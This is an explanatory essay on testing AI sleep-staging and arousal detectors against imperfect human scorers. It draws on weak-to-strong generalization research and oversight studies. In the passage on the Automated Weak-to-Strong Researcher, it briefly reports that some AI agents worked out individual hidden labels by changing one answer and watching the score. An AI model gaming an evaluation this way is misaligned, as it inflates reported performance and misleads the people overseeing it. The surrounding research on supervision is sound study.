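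Bakker and colleagues report average times in each stage that imply a chance agreement of about 0.33, mainly because N2 filled about half of the night. Raw agreement between two scorers was therefore about 0.62 × 0.67 + 0.33, or 74.5%. This fits the paper's statement that two scorers agreed on fewer than 75% of epochs. The square root of 0.745 gives a ceiling of about 86% for the average scorer.

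Anderer and colleagues report Somnolyzer's raw agreement with the consensus as 85%, so the floor needs no conversion. This is about one percentage point below the approximate ceiling and nearly four points below the strict one. Somnolyzer also falls short on the other two panels, agreeing with each panel's consensus on 83% of epochs. The same method gives ceilings of about 86% for the panel of nine and 84% for the panel of twelve.

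Neither paper reports these ceilings, which are estimates from published averages. A small error in the first one would matter, because if the six scorers actually agreed with each other on 72% of epochs, their ceiling would be 85%, the same as Somnolyzer's floor.

Somnolyzer may still be more accurate than the average scorer, even though it failed the test. The average scorer could reach the 86% ceiling only if scorers never agreed on a wrong stage, which is unlikely, so their true accuracy is probably lower. Their kappa with the leave-one-out consensus was 0.69, or about 79% raw agreement. If the floor's assumption holds for people as well as for Somnolyzer, the average scorer is between 79% and 86% accurate and Somnolyzer is at least 85% accurate, so Somnolyzer is probably more accurate.

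But the panel's makeup gives some reason to doubt the floor's assumption. *Modeling the Impact of Inter-Rater Disagreement on Sleep Statistics* (van Gorp, van Gilst and colleagues, 2023) says the six scorers came from three centres, two from each, though Bakker and colleagues say five sites. As on the panel of twelve, a convention shared by two centres could decide the vote. Somnolyzer learned from other scorers, but if they followed the same convention, it could have learned it too.

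Another program appears to pass the test on the same 70 nights. Stephansen, Olesen and colleagues (2018) report in *Neural network analysis of sleep stages enables efficient diagnosis of narcolepsy* that their best model matched the six scorers' consensus on 87% of epochs, slightly above the estimated ceiling of 86%.

However, this ceiling can't be used for their model, because the two groups evidently processed the data differently. When Stephansen and colleagues tested their program against leave-one-out consensuses, its average raw agreement was 85%, the same as Somnolyzer's, but its kappa was 0.74, while Somnolyzer's was 0.78. Stephansen and colleagues divided tied epochs equally between the leading stages, while Bakker and colleagues gave more weight to the scorers who agreed best with the group. The groups may also have included different amounts of the recordings. Van Gorp and colleagues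 kept only epochs that every scorer had labelled, which removed an average of 93 minutes from the start of each recording and 122 from the end. Choices like these can decide the result when a program passes or fails by one percentage point, so the floor and the ceiling need to come from the same epochs.

### A shared habit in 1,000 events

A program can agree with people more than they agree with each other by always choosing the more popular label for each item. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, confirmed this with simulated annotators who chose between two labels at random, with probabilities that depended on the item. A simple model trained on two such annotators' labels had an average kappa of 0.35 with them on new items, compared with 0.16 between the two annotators.

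The simulated items had no correct answers, only more and less popular ones. Adding correct answers shows what a program's higher agreement can hide.

Suppose scorers must decide whether each of 1,000 events is an arousal. On 800 of them, each scorer is independently right 80% of the time. On the other 200, each scorer is wrong 80% of the time because of a habit they all learned, such as overlooking faint changes in the EEG. The average scorer is right on 640 events in the first group and 40 in the second, or 68% of all events.

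Two scorers agree when both give the prevailing answer (0.8 × 0.8) or when neither does (0.2 × 0.2), which adds up to 68% for both kinds of event. No one can tell from the scorers' agreement that the prevailing answer is right on 800 events and wrong on 200.

Suppose one detector always gives the prevailing answer, including on the 200 events where the habit makes that answer wrong, and another detector is always correct.

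| | Habit-following detector | Perfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with each scorer | 80% | 68% |
| Agreement with the majority of three scorers | 89.6% | 73.8% |
| True accuracy | 80% | 100% |

The habit-following detector is more accurate than the average scorer, by 80% to 68%. It gains 160 events by avoiding the scorers' random mistakes and loses only the 40 on which a scorer would not have followed the habit. Yet both measures of agreement rank it above the perfect detector, because the perfect detector agrees less with the scorers' labels when it classifies the 200 events affected by the habit correctly.

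The test by Xu and colleagues gives the same ranking. The approximate ceiling for three scorers is √0.68, or 82.5%, and the strict ceiling is 88.7%. The habit-following detector exceeds both ceilings, while the perfect detector exceeds neither. The test correctly indicates that the habit-following detector beats the average scorer, but it estimates the detector's true accuracy as 89.6% or more, when the actual figure is only 80%.

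The floor is wrong because its assumption is false. The majority is wrong on about 262 events, and the habit-following detector corrects 83 of these mistakes and repeats 179. Agreement with the majority therefore overstates the detector's accuracy by the difference, which is 96 events or 9.6 percentage points.

In this example, the detector's lead is real because the habit affects only a fifth of the events. If the habit affected more of them, the lead would shrink and then reverse, but every figure researchers could observe would stay the same.

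| Events affected by the habit | Average scorer's true accuracy | Detector's true accuracy | Scorers' agreement with each other | Detector's agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 100% | 68% | 89.6% |
| 20% | 68% | 80% | 68% | 89.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 68% | 89.6% |
| 60% | 44% | 40% | 68% | 89.6% |

The detector passes the test in every row, although in the third it is no better than the average scorer and in the fourth it is worse. Testing more events would not correct these wrong verdicts. The confidence score is already above 0.9 with 1,000 events and the approximate ceiling, and with 10,000 events it would be almost exactly 1, even in those two rows.

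A habit is unlikely to mislead scorers on half of all epochs in a night, since they would then do no better than a coin toss between two stages. That error rate is more plausible within a narrower group, such as arousals with no visible trigger or short stretches of slow waves. But even a much less common habit can make the floor too high. In this example, it does so once it affects more than 10.4% of events.

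### A detector that marks nothing

The test uses raw accuracy, so, like raw agreement, it works poorly for rare events. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 seconds are arousal, and nine scorers each independently miss 20 of those seconds and wrongly mark 30 others. Each scorer is then right on 950 seconds. Any two scorers agree on about 922 seconds, which gives an approximate ceiling of 96.0%. The strict ceiling is 96.5%.

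The majority vote of the nine scorers will mark only about 20 seconds, because their wrong marks rarely coincide. A detector that never marks an arousal will therefore agree with the majority on 98% of seconds and pass the test. This result is correct, since the detector is right on 960 seconds out of 1,000 and so is more accurate than the average scorer, but it is useless because the detector finds no arousals.

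This problem affects the sleep-stage results less, because a program that labelled every epoch N2 would be right only about half the time. For arousals, researchers would need a version of the test based on a measure such as the F1-score, or would have to restrict the test to seconds that at least one scorer or program had marked.

### Checking a few answers

Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of verified answers to test both assumptions. In their 2023 version, they also give collusion between annotators as an example of how the assumptions could fail. A habit that scorers learned from the same manual or teacher can unintentionally have the same effect.

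The number of verified answers needed depends on how often the consensus is wrong, because the floor's assumption concerns only the items on which it is wrong. In the example with 200 affected events, 100 verified events chosen at random would include about 26 on which the majority was wrong. The detector would repeat the mistake on about 18 of these and correct it on about eight. If it were equally likely to repeat or correct a mistake, it would repeat 18 or more of the 26 only about 4% of the time. But if the consensus were wrong on only 5% of events, 100 verified events would include about five mistakes, too few to test the assumption well.

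Researchers who only want to know whether a program is more accurate than a scorer need fewer verified answers, because they can check only the events where the two disagree. When the two agree, both are right or both are wrong, so those events can't show which is more accurate. The habit-following detector disagrees with any one scorer on about 200 of the 1,000 events and is right on 160 of these. If researchers checked 50 randomly chosen disagreements, they would find the detector right on about 40. If the habit affected half of all events, they would find it right on only about 25. This comparison requires neither the ceiling nor the floor, and it would reveal a difference that agreement data could not, however much researchers collected.

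However, checking only disagreements can't show how accurate the detector or the scorer is. In the example with 200 affected events, both make the same mistake on about 160 events, and none of these would be checked. To find shared errors, researchers also have to verify some of the answers on which the two agree.

The verified answers must also be independent of the habit. Xu and colleagues could count the coloured objects in their images. For deep sleep, researchers could measure the slow waves in a sample of epochs. But scorers have to judge whether an EEG shift was abrupt enough to be an arousal, and a more senior scorer who learned the same habit would confirm the mistake.

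## Models trained to imitate weaker judges when the truth was known

Sleep researchers can rarely check whether a program corrected the mistakes in its training labels or copied them. In other fields, researchers have trained models on a fallible judge's answers, then tested both judge and model against better answers withheld from training. The models often beat the judges, but mainly by removing mistakes that followed no pattern the model could learn.

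### Random and consistent mistakes

Suppose a detector learns from 1,000 stretches of EEG that look alike. All are arousals, but the scorer mislabelled 200 of them at random as "no arousal". The detector can't tell those 200 from the other 800, so it must give all of them the same answer. It answers "arousal" because that matches the most labels, and so it is right every time, even though only 80% of its training labels were correct.

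This works if the correct label is the most common one for each kind of case and the detector has enough examples of each kind. With five examples and a 20% error rate, the wrong label would be in the majority about 6% of the time. With 25 examples, it would be less than 0.1% of the time.

Now suppose that 200 of the 1,000 arousals are faint, and the scorer labels every faint one "no arousal" and every other one correctly. The labels are again 80% accurate. But the detector can tell faint arousals from strong ones, so it can learn to label the faint ones "no arousal" too. It will then agree with the scorer 100% of the time and be right 80% of the time. More labels from the same scorer would not correct this error.

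Whether a mistake is random also depends on the information the model receives. A tired scorer may miss more arousals towards morning. If a network receives only short stretches of signal, with nothing to indicate the hour, these misses will be effectively random for it and will largely cancel out. If it also receives the time, it could learn to mark fewer arousals at 5 a.m.

### Psychologists and the formulas fitted to their judgements

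Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested whether a model of an expert could outperform the expert. The data came from 861 psychiatric patients at seven American hospitals and clinics, each diagnosed with either psychosis or neurosis. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists saw each patient's scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, and rated the patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula that predicted their ratings from a weighted sum of 11 MMPI scores. He did not use the diagnoses to choose the weights.

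Goldberg then calculated how well the ratings and the formulas correlated with the diagnoses:

| | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Typical formula fitted to one psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average rating of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Formula fitted to the average rating | 0.33 |
| Weighted sum fitted to the diagnoses themselves | 0.46 |

In 25 of 29 cases, the formula was more accurate than the psychologist it imitated. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of cases. Xu and colleagues cite this study as an early example of a model that learned from experts and outperformed them.

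The formulas gained because they were consistent. A psychologist who is bored or tired may rate the same scores differently on different days, but a formula can't. Goldberg expresses the gain as

gain = G × Re × (1 − Rs) − C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

where G measures how closely the psychologist's weights match the best ones, Re is the correlation that the best weights achieve, and Rs measures how well the formula predicts the psychologist's ratings. C represents any skill that a weighted sum can't capture. For the typical psychologist, the first term is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23, or 0.072, and the second is about 0.045, which leaves a gain of roughly 0.03. For the average of all 29, most of the inconsistency had already cancelled out. The first term fell to 0.036, the second rose to about 0.053, and the formula did slightly worse than the people.

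The same figures show how much error the formulas copied from the psychologists. A formula's correlation with the diagnosis is G × Re, which for the typical psychologist is 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. With the best weights it would have been 0.46, so copying the psychologist's weights lowered the correlation by 0.15, about five times as much as consistency raised it. The formula fitted to the average of all 29 psychologists was still 0.13 below the best weights, so most of the loss came from weights that the psychologists had in common. (The best weights have a slight advantage because Goldberg fitted them to the same patients.) Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser's 1965 warning that if judges share "common misconceptions" about the evidence, a model of the judges will reproduce them.

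The diagnoses were also human judgements. Goldberg marks only three of the seven groups of patients as "uncontaminated", presumably because the people who diagnosed them had not used the MMPI. In the largest of these groups, with 181 patients, the typical formula did worse than the typical psychologist (0.13 compared with 0.20). Across all three, weighted by number of patients, the formulas did about 0.02 worse. The evidence that the formulas beat the psychologists is therefore weakest where the diagnoses were most independent.

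### A strong language model taught by a weak one

Goldberg's formulas were far simpler than the people they imitated. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied the opposite case, in which the learner is more capable than its teacher. They wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

They first trained a small language model on correct answers to a task and used it as the supervisor. It labelled new examples, making some mistakes, and the researchers trained a larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers. They then tested all three on examples with known answers and calculated

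share of the gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (comparison model − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the comparison model 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied all of the supervisor's answers would recover none of it.

| Task | Share recovered with ordinary training | Effect of the best method |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and largest student, up from about 25% |
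| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but over 40% in some cases where the models were closer in size | Clear gains from training a chain of models, each slightly larger than the last |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | A gain of 10 to 20 percentage points from first training the student on the replies without the preferences |

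Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every setting. But on the chatbot task, the "correct" answers are people's preferences, so that result shows only how well the student matched those preferences.

Large models were probably trained on text that answers many of the language questions, so the supervisor's labels may only have drawn out knowledge the student already had. An experiment with photographs largely avoided this problem, because the students had learned visual features without labels. A student trained by a supervisor that was right 56.6% of the time was right 64.2% of the time, while a student trained on correct labels was right 74.9% of the time. The first student therefore recovered about 42% of the gap between its supervisor and the student trained on correct labels.

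### How the students copied mistakes

On questions with two possible answers, a student that was always right would agree with its supervisor as often as the supervisor was right. Burns and colleagues found that ordinary students agreed with their supervisors more than that, often noticeably. For example, if a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, the student must have repeated the supervisor's mistakes on at least 10% of them.

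When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, copying tended to increase during training. On the chatbot task, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training examples. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised the share recovered by about 5 percentage points on that task and 15 on the language questions, but the researchers needed the correct answers to find the peak. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) derives a similar pattern mathematically for a simple network with plenty of data. The network first corrects its teacher's labels, and further training can then make it worse.

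Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to do so. Burns and colleagues reduced copying further by changing what the student was trained to match:

loss = (1 − α) × mismatch with the supervisor's label + α × mismatch with the student's own answer

The student's own answer here is its current prediction, converted to a firm yes or no. The weight α starts at zero and rises to 0.75 for the largest students, so a student that confidently disagrees with its supervisor receives a smaller penalty. This method recovered nearly 80% of the gap on the language questions, mainly by reducing the number of mistakes the student copied.

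It can help only if the student's own answer tends to be better than the label. If the student has already learned the supervisor's mistake, the second term will reinforce it. The method also assumed that yes and no were about equally common, and Burns and colleagues report poor results from this kind of training when one was much more common. Arousals fill only a few per cent of the night, so the method might not work for them without changes.

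In a smaller experiment with science questions, the researchers controlled the type of mistake. They trained simple classifiers on features from a language model and gave the supervisor only some of the features that the student had. The student could therefore reproduce all of the supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, and it hardly improved on them. The researchers then randomly flipped enough of the correct labels to match the supervisor's error rate. A student trained on these labels was much more accurate than the labels themselves.

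Finally, they added random flips to the supervisor's own labels. The student's accuracy came close to the supervisor's accuracy before the flips, so the student had removed the random mistakes and kept the consistent ones. Sleep labels probably contain a similar mixture, since scorers have habits they learned in training and also make occasional slips.

Burns and colleagues also made copying trivially easy by adding the supervisor's answer to the text of each question. The share recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%, and even with the modified loss it fell from about 80% to 5%. They warn that their main results may be too optimistic, because future models that learn from human text may be very good at predicting human mistakes, whereas the students in this study had no practice at predicting the mistakes of small language models.

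### Later measurements of inherited error

A student and its supervisor may make the same mistake because the student learned it from the supervisor or because the question is hard. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) separated these causes by looking at questions that the supervisor got wrong but a strong model trained on correct answers got right. Across 180 training runs, the student got 28.1% of these questions wrong. This is a reasonable estimate of how often mistakes passed from supervisor to student, although some of the errors could be due to chance differences between training runs.

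Goel and colleagues also dispute how Burns and colleagues explained their results. If weak labels only draw out what the student already knows, the student should do no better than a strong model trained on correct answers. But when that model was wrong and the supervisor was right, the student was right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues conclude that the student also learned new things from the supervisor. Some of these correct answers may have been luck, because two training runs of the same model won't make exactly the same mistakes.

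On average, the supervisors were right 79.2% of the time, their students 82.5% and the strong models trained on correct answers 86.3%, so the students recovered about 46% of the gap between their supervisors and the strong models. Goel and colleagues estimate that the best possible student would reach 89.2% if it could combine the strong model's knowledge with the supervisor's. Measured against that figure, the students recovered only 33% of the gap.

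Students gained less when they and their supervisors already made similar mistakes. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, and it was still −0.35 after the researchers allowed for the difference in accuracy between the two models.

A student model's earlier training also affects whether it outperforms its supervisor. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 471 snapshots of two language models from different points in their initial training on general text, and trained each one on labels from a smaller supervisor model. The early snapshots did not outperform the supervisor. Later ones did, but their accuracy then levelled off, which Yao and colleagues attribute to errors in the supervisor's labels.

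The arousal detector learned sleep stages and then arousals from scorers, so it had no comparable source of knowledge about sleep. It may therefore have been less able than a large language model to correct for its scorers' mistakes.

### Methods that nearly close the gap

Two projects from 2026 came close to recovering the whole gap, but both used correct answers along the way.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (*Trust Functions*, 2026) trained a small network to predict from a weak model's internal activity whether its label was correct, then trained student models on only the labels rated most trustworthy. On general-knowledge questions, five of eight students did about as well as if they had learned from correct answers, one did significantly better and two did worse. But the small network had to be trained on questions with known answers, and although it worked on new questions of the same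 type, it worked less well on a different type of task.

The researchers also tried keeping only the labels on which two weak models agreed. Compared with choosing labels at random, this helped five of the eight students and harmed the other three, which were the largest from one family of models. Agreement was therefore an unreliable way to find correct labels, even between two separate models.

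In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues assigned the problem to AI agents at Anthropic. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a set of chat preferences. The agents recovered 97% in a combined 800 hours of work. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another of their successful methods failed on coding.

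The agents could submit answers as often as they liked, and each time they received a score based on the correct labels. Some worked out individual labels by changing one answer and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had removed the correct labels from the agents' training data, but the search for a method still depended on those labels. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the better methods on a larger model in Anthropic's own training system, the gain was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise.

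*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyses a theoretical model in which ordinary training on biased labels does not converge on the truth, however much data the student receives. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) explain that when a simple linear rule relates the student to its supervisors, the student inherits any error it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of their examples, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

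Li and Cai also show why comparing supervisors can't reveal an error they share. Each label is the truth plus that supervisor's error. If the truth were higher by some amount and every supervisor's error were lower by the same amount, the labels would be the same. They construct two such cases, with identical supervisor labels and student predictions. Training on the first supervisor's labels makes the student better than that supervisor in one case and worse in the other. Correct labels can distinguish the two cases, but no amount of unlabelled data can.

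Their proofs don't cover large neural networks trained in the usual way, so we can't use them to calculate how many correct labels a sleep study would need. The experimental results are consistent with the proofs on the main point. Students regularly outperform their supervisors, but researchers in these studies could not measure how much error a student had inherited without better answers to compare it with.

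### What a new panel of scorers can expose

Pitkänen and colleagues tested the arousal detector against a new panel of scorers, which let them expose habits that only the training scorers had, such as marking long arousals, which the detector probably learned from them.

But a new panel can't expose habits that the whole profession shares. Suppose a detector learns from one centre's labels for 1,000 events. A local habit makes 100 of the labels wrong, and a habit common to all scorers makes another 100 wrong. The detector learns both habits. A new panel's consensus contains only the mistakes caused by the common habit.

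| Reference | Detector that learned both habits | Perfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from the training centre | 100% | 80% |
| Consensus of the new panel | 90% | 90% |
| Correct answers | 80% | 100% |

The detector's agreement falls from 100% to 90% with the new panel, which exposes the local habit. But a perfect detector would also score 90%. Each detector disagrees with the panel on 100 events, and the scores don't show that the panel is right where it disagrees with the first detector and wrong where it disagrees with the perfect one.

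Researchers who have verified enough events to train a second program on correct labels could use Goel and colleagues' comparison to tell whether the first program's mistakes were copied from its labellers or made because the events are hard to label.

Researchers without correct answers could still measure how easily a program learns a labelling habit. Burns and colleagues flipped the labels of the longest questions in several sets, and their student models learned this error much faster than a real supervisor's mistakes. A sleep laboratory could delete every arousal shorter than five seconds from a copy of its training labels, retrain the network and count how many short arousals it still marks. If it marks almost none, it probably also learned other habits of that kind from the original labels, though the experiment would not reveal which ones.

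## Arousal detection checked against daytime sleepiness

If medical researchers judge a new test for a disease against the established one, every disagreement counts as an error by the new test, however good the new test is. *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?* (Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks, 2008) proposes looking instead at what happens to the patients. For arousals, researchers could look at how sleepy people are the next day. A 2020 study compared a detector's arousal counts with sleepiness, but did not do the same for scorers' counts.

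### A fair umpire

Glasziou and colleagues advise researchers comparing two tests to concentrate on the patients about whom the tests disagree. They recommend settling those disagreements with a "fair umpire", a further measure that can be imperfect as long as it distinguishes sick people from healthy ones and doesn't favour either test. They allow the umpire to be a cause of the disease, another test result, or a consequence of the disease, such as how patients fare or respond to treatment.

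When a third measure is used to judge between two tests, its fairness matters more than its accuracy. Suppose the tests disagree about 100 patients, and the new test is right about 60 of them. If the third measure is right only 60% of the time, whichever test is correct, it will agree with the new test on about 52 patients (36 of the 60 and 16 of the 40), which is a small majority for the better test.

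Now suppose the umpire is right 70% of the time but shares some of the old test's errors. It agrees with the old test on all 40 patients the old test gets right and on 30 of the 60 it gets wrong. The old test then appears better, by 70 to 30, although it is worse. A second panel of scorers used as the umpire for arousals could share the first panel's errors in this way, because both panels learned the same rules.

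The price of an inaccurate umpire is that researchers need many more cases. If the new test is right in a share q of the disagreements, and the umpire is right with probability u, then

share of disagreements won by the new test = ½ + 2 × (q − ½) × (u − ½)

If q is 80%, the new test wins 80% of disagreements when the umpire is perfect, but only 56% when the umpire is right 60% of the time. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, researchers would need about 20 disagreements in the first case and about 540 in the second.

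### Two tuberculosis tests and 15 later cases

In *Prognostic Value of a T-Cell-Based Interferon-Gamma Biomarker in Child Tuberculosis Contacts*, Bakir, Millington and colleagues used later illness to compare two tests for tuberculosis infection, the traditional skin test and a newer blood test. They gave both tests to 908 children in Istanbul who lived with an infected adult, then followed the children for an average of 1.3 years. Fifteen developed tuberculosis.

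| Results at the start | Children who later developed tuberculosis |
|---|---|
| Positive on both tests | 10 |
| Positive on the blood test only | 1 |
| Positive on the skin test only | 2 |
| Negative on both tests | 2 |

Only three of the 15 cases distinguish between the tests, and they split two to one, so they can't show which test is better at finding children who will fall ill. The blood test has a different advantage. It was positive in 381 children and the skin test in 550, so doctors who relied on the blood test could treat fewer children and still reach a similar number of those at risk. Bakir and colleagues base their cautious case for the blood test on this. (Two of them had financial interests in such tests.)

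Later illness was also not a completely fair way to compare the tests. Doctors gave 688 of the children a preventive drug, partly because of their skin test results. If the drug worked, it prevented some cases among children with positive skin tests and made that test look less accurate. On the other hand, the paediatrician who diagnosed the later cases had read the skin tests but did not know the blood test results. Laboratory cultures confirmed only three of the cases, so knowing the skin test results could have influenced some of the other diagnoses, although two independent clinicians reviewed the evidence for them.

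Hill, Jackson-Sillah and colleagues (2008) made a similar comparison in The Gambia. The skin test and the blood test were each positive in just over half of the people who later fell ill, but 71% were positive on at least one. They concluded that the blood test should not replace the skin test there, and that a positive result on either might be the best reason to treat.

### Checking some agreements too

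Disagreements can show which test is better, but not how accurate either one is. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, illustrate this with invented results for 3,000 patients:

| New test | Old test | Patients | Share who have the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 1,800 | 95% |
| Positive | Negative | 600 | 40% |
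| Negative | Positive | 200 | 15% |
| Negative | Negative | 400 | 15% |

If the old test is the reference, the new test appears to find 90% of the sick patients. If researchers correctly settle the disagreements but trust all the agreements, the figure rises to 98.6%. The true figure is 95.6%, because both tests missed the same 60 sick patients and wrongly flagged the same 90 healthy ones.

Hawkins and colleagues therefore recommend checking a random sample of the agreements as well. In their example, checking 200 patients from each row gives about the same precision as checking 1,450 patients chosen without regard to the first two tests.

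Medicine still has no standard procedure for replacing a reference standard. For their August 2026 review, *When and how to replace a new reference standard for medical tests*, White, Langendam and colleagues screened 5,396 studies and found only 13 that described how to replace one. The reviewers identify three main tasks: showing that the current reference is imperfect, comparing the candidates to replace it, and deciding when to accept a new one. Six of the 13 studies had established a reference for a particular condition, and five of those six used a composite, which combines several tests. A composite for arousals could not fairly judge between an AI system and human scorers if it included scorers' labels.

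### A detector trained on 2,889 nights

Brink-Kjaer, Olesen and colleagues introduced the Multimodal Arousal Detector in *Automatic detection of cortical arousals in sleep* (2020), six years before Pitkänen and colleagues published theirs. It is a neural network that takes EEG, eye movements and chin muscle activity as input. For each second, it estimates the probability that the sleeper is having an arousal and the probability that they are awake. It was trained on 2,889 nights, of which 2,308 came from a study of men aged 67 or older and the rest from a study of families in Cleveland.

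The researchers first compared the detector with technicians. Nine technicians scored 60 nights, with five scoring each night. For each night, the researchers left out one technician at a time and compared both that technician and the detector with the consensus of the other four, which included an arousal if at least two of them had marked it.

The detector's average F1-score was 0.69. The technicians averaged 0.60, or 0.64 without one who scored 0.32. The detector did significantly better than five of the nine technicians and did not differ significantly from the other four. The best technician scored 0.71, compared with 0.70 for the detector on the same nights.

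Brink-Kjaer and colleagues point out that training pushes the network towards the average technician's decision, and that the consensus is an estimate of the same average. The detector's lead could therefore mean only that its scoring was more typical.

### Arousals and the edges of the screen

The researchers also found an error that many scorers share, without needing more scorers to find it. Scoring software usually shows the night in 30-second screens. An arousal can begin at any moment, so over thousands of screens the marks should be spread evenly from left to right. But in both studies that supplied the training data, scorers marked more arousals in the middle and later part of the screen than near its beginning. Brink-Kjaer and colleagues think the software's display is the likely cause.

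The detector did not reproduce this pattern, although it had learned from labels that contained it. It received the signals in five-minute stretches with nothing to show where each screen began, so it could not learn the scorers' habit. This is a real case of a program removing an error that its labellers shared.

The detector scores lower on measures of agreement because it ignores the screen edges. Its second-by-second F1-score on new nights from the two studies was 0.71 in the part of the screen from 10 to 25 seconds, but 0.69 and 0.68 over the whole screen. The timing of the marks is evidence that the detector was right to ignore the edges, and this evidence doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about a particular arousal. But an even spread doesn't show that the individual marks are correct, since marks placed at random would also be evenly spread.

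### Naps the next day

To check whether the detector's output was clinically meaningful, Brink-Kjaer and colleagues used the multiple sleep latency test, in which a person tries to nap four or five times during the day. A shorter average time to fall asleep means greater sleepiness. They had 1,447 tests, each done after a night of polysomnography, from 873 people in the Wisconsin Sleep Cohort, a study whose participants returned about every four years.

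For this analysis, the detector's count was broader than the usual arousal index because it also included longer awakenings. The researchers combined the two because the lengths of the detected events showed no natural break at 15 seconds, where the scoring rules start to treat an event as wakefulness.

People with twice as many arousals per hour fell asleep 40 seconds sooner on average (95% confidence interval about 11 to 72 seconds). The estimate adjusts for age, sex, body mass index, usual sleep duration, sleep on the two previous nights and time awake after first falling asleep. The table compares it with results for other measures from the same nights.

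| Measure, when it doubles | Change in time to fall asleep | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All arousals | 40 seconds shorter | 0.0075 |
| All arousals, ignoring time awake at night | 13 seconds shorter | 0.37 |
| All breathing disturbances | 39 seconds shorter | 0.00005 |
| Breathing disturbances with an arousal | 28 seconds shorter | 0.0003 |
| Breathing disturbances without an arousal | 31 seconds shorter | 0.002 |
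| Arousals with no visible trigger | 1 second longer | 0.97 |

The result for arousals disappears without an adjustment for time awake. People who spent more of the night awake took longer to fall asleep the next day, perhaps because some people sleep badly at any hour. They also tended to have more arousals, so the effects of arousals and time awake partly cancel out unless researchers separate them. That is a good reason to adjust, but the result would be more convincing if it also held without the adjustment. The detector also supplied both the arousal count and the time awake, so its mistakes could affect both measures.

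The arousal count also explains very little of the variation in sleepiness between people. Age, time awake and the other background factors accounted for 13.4% of it. The best model added the arousal count, the typical length of arousals with no visible trigger, and one type of breathing disturbance, and accounted for 15.1%. A model with all breathing disturbances and the length of those arousals, but no arousal count, accounted for 15.0%.

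### No such test for the scorers

No one had independently scored arousals in the 1,447 nights, so Brink-Kjaer and colleagues could not calculate how well scorers' counts from the same nights would have predicted sleepiness. The nap tests are modest evidence that the detector's counts measure something real, but they can't show whether those counts are better than a scorer's.

Scoring those nights by hand would probably not settle the question either, because the association is weak. The published p-value implies a correlation of about 0.07 between the detector's arousal counts and sleepiness after the adjustments. If scorers' counts had a correlation of 0.05 with sleepiness and 0.7 with the detector's counts, researchers would need about 12,000 nap tests to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 0.07 and 0.05. With 1,447 tests, they would have that chance only if scorers'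 counts were almost unrelated to sleepiness. Brink-Kjaer and colleagues knew of no other large collection that combined polysomnograms with nap tests.

Nap tests take most of a day, but a new study could use fewer of them by following the first principle of Glasziou and colleagues. The detector and a scorer could each count arousals in many people's overnight recordings, and researchers could then invite only the people whose two counts differed most to take a nap test. People with nearly equal counts would add little to the comparison.

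### Does sleepiness favour either side?

Next-day sleepiness has an advantage over later tuberculosis for judging between an AI and its human labellers, because the naps followed so soon after the recording that no doctor could have treated anyone on the basis of that night's arousal count. Someone still has to judge from the EEG when each nap began, but this judgement comes from a different recording, and there is no obvious reason why its errors would favour the detector or the scorers.

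However, daytime sleepiness may be more strongly associated with some kinds of arousal than with others. In the Wisconsin data, people with more breathing-related arousals were sleepier. Arousals with no visible trigger made up more than half of the total but showed no association with sleepiness. Brink-Kjaer and colleagues say that technicians often mark arousals systematically only after a breathing event or leg movement. The scoring rules require technicians to mark every arousal, but counts from a technician who marked only those arousals might predict sleepiness better than counts from a detector that found every one.

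Daytime sleepiness is an unfair test here if the aim is to follow the manual. However, the technician's shortcut may be better than the manual at finding the events that make people tired. The researchers suggest that different kinds of arousal may have different effects, but say they would need larger samples to examine this.

The table also shows that a program could look clinically valid on this test by counting pauses in breathing and calling them arousals. A count of breathing disturbances was related to sleepiness about as strongly as the arousal count, and the statistical evidence for it was better. The Multimodal Arousal Detector received no breathing signals, so it is unlikely to have counted pauses directly. The 2026 detector does receive the air pressure at the nose, so anyone who tests it against sleepiness should check whether its counts add anything to a count of breathing events.

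### Narcolepsy and prostate cancer

Some diseases provide a clearer check than sleepiness does. People with type 1 narcolepsy lack hypocretin, a brain chemical that helps keep people awake, and doctors can measure the shortage in spinal fluid. Patients' sleep can show signs of wakefulness, light sleep and REM sleep at the same time. In 2018, Stephansen and colleagues used these mixtures to identify the disease, using a sleep-staging network that gives a probability for every stage. Their marker correctly identified 91% of people with type 1 narcolepsy and 96% of people without it.

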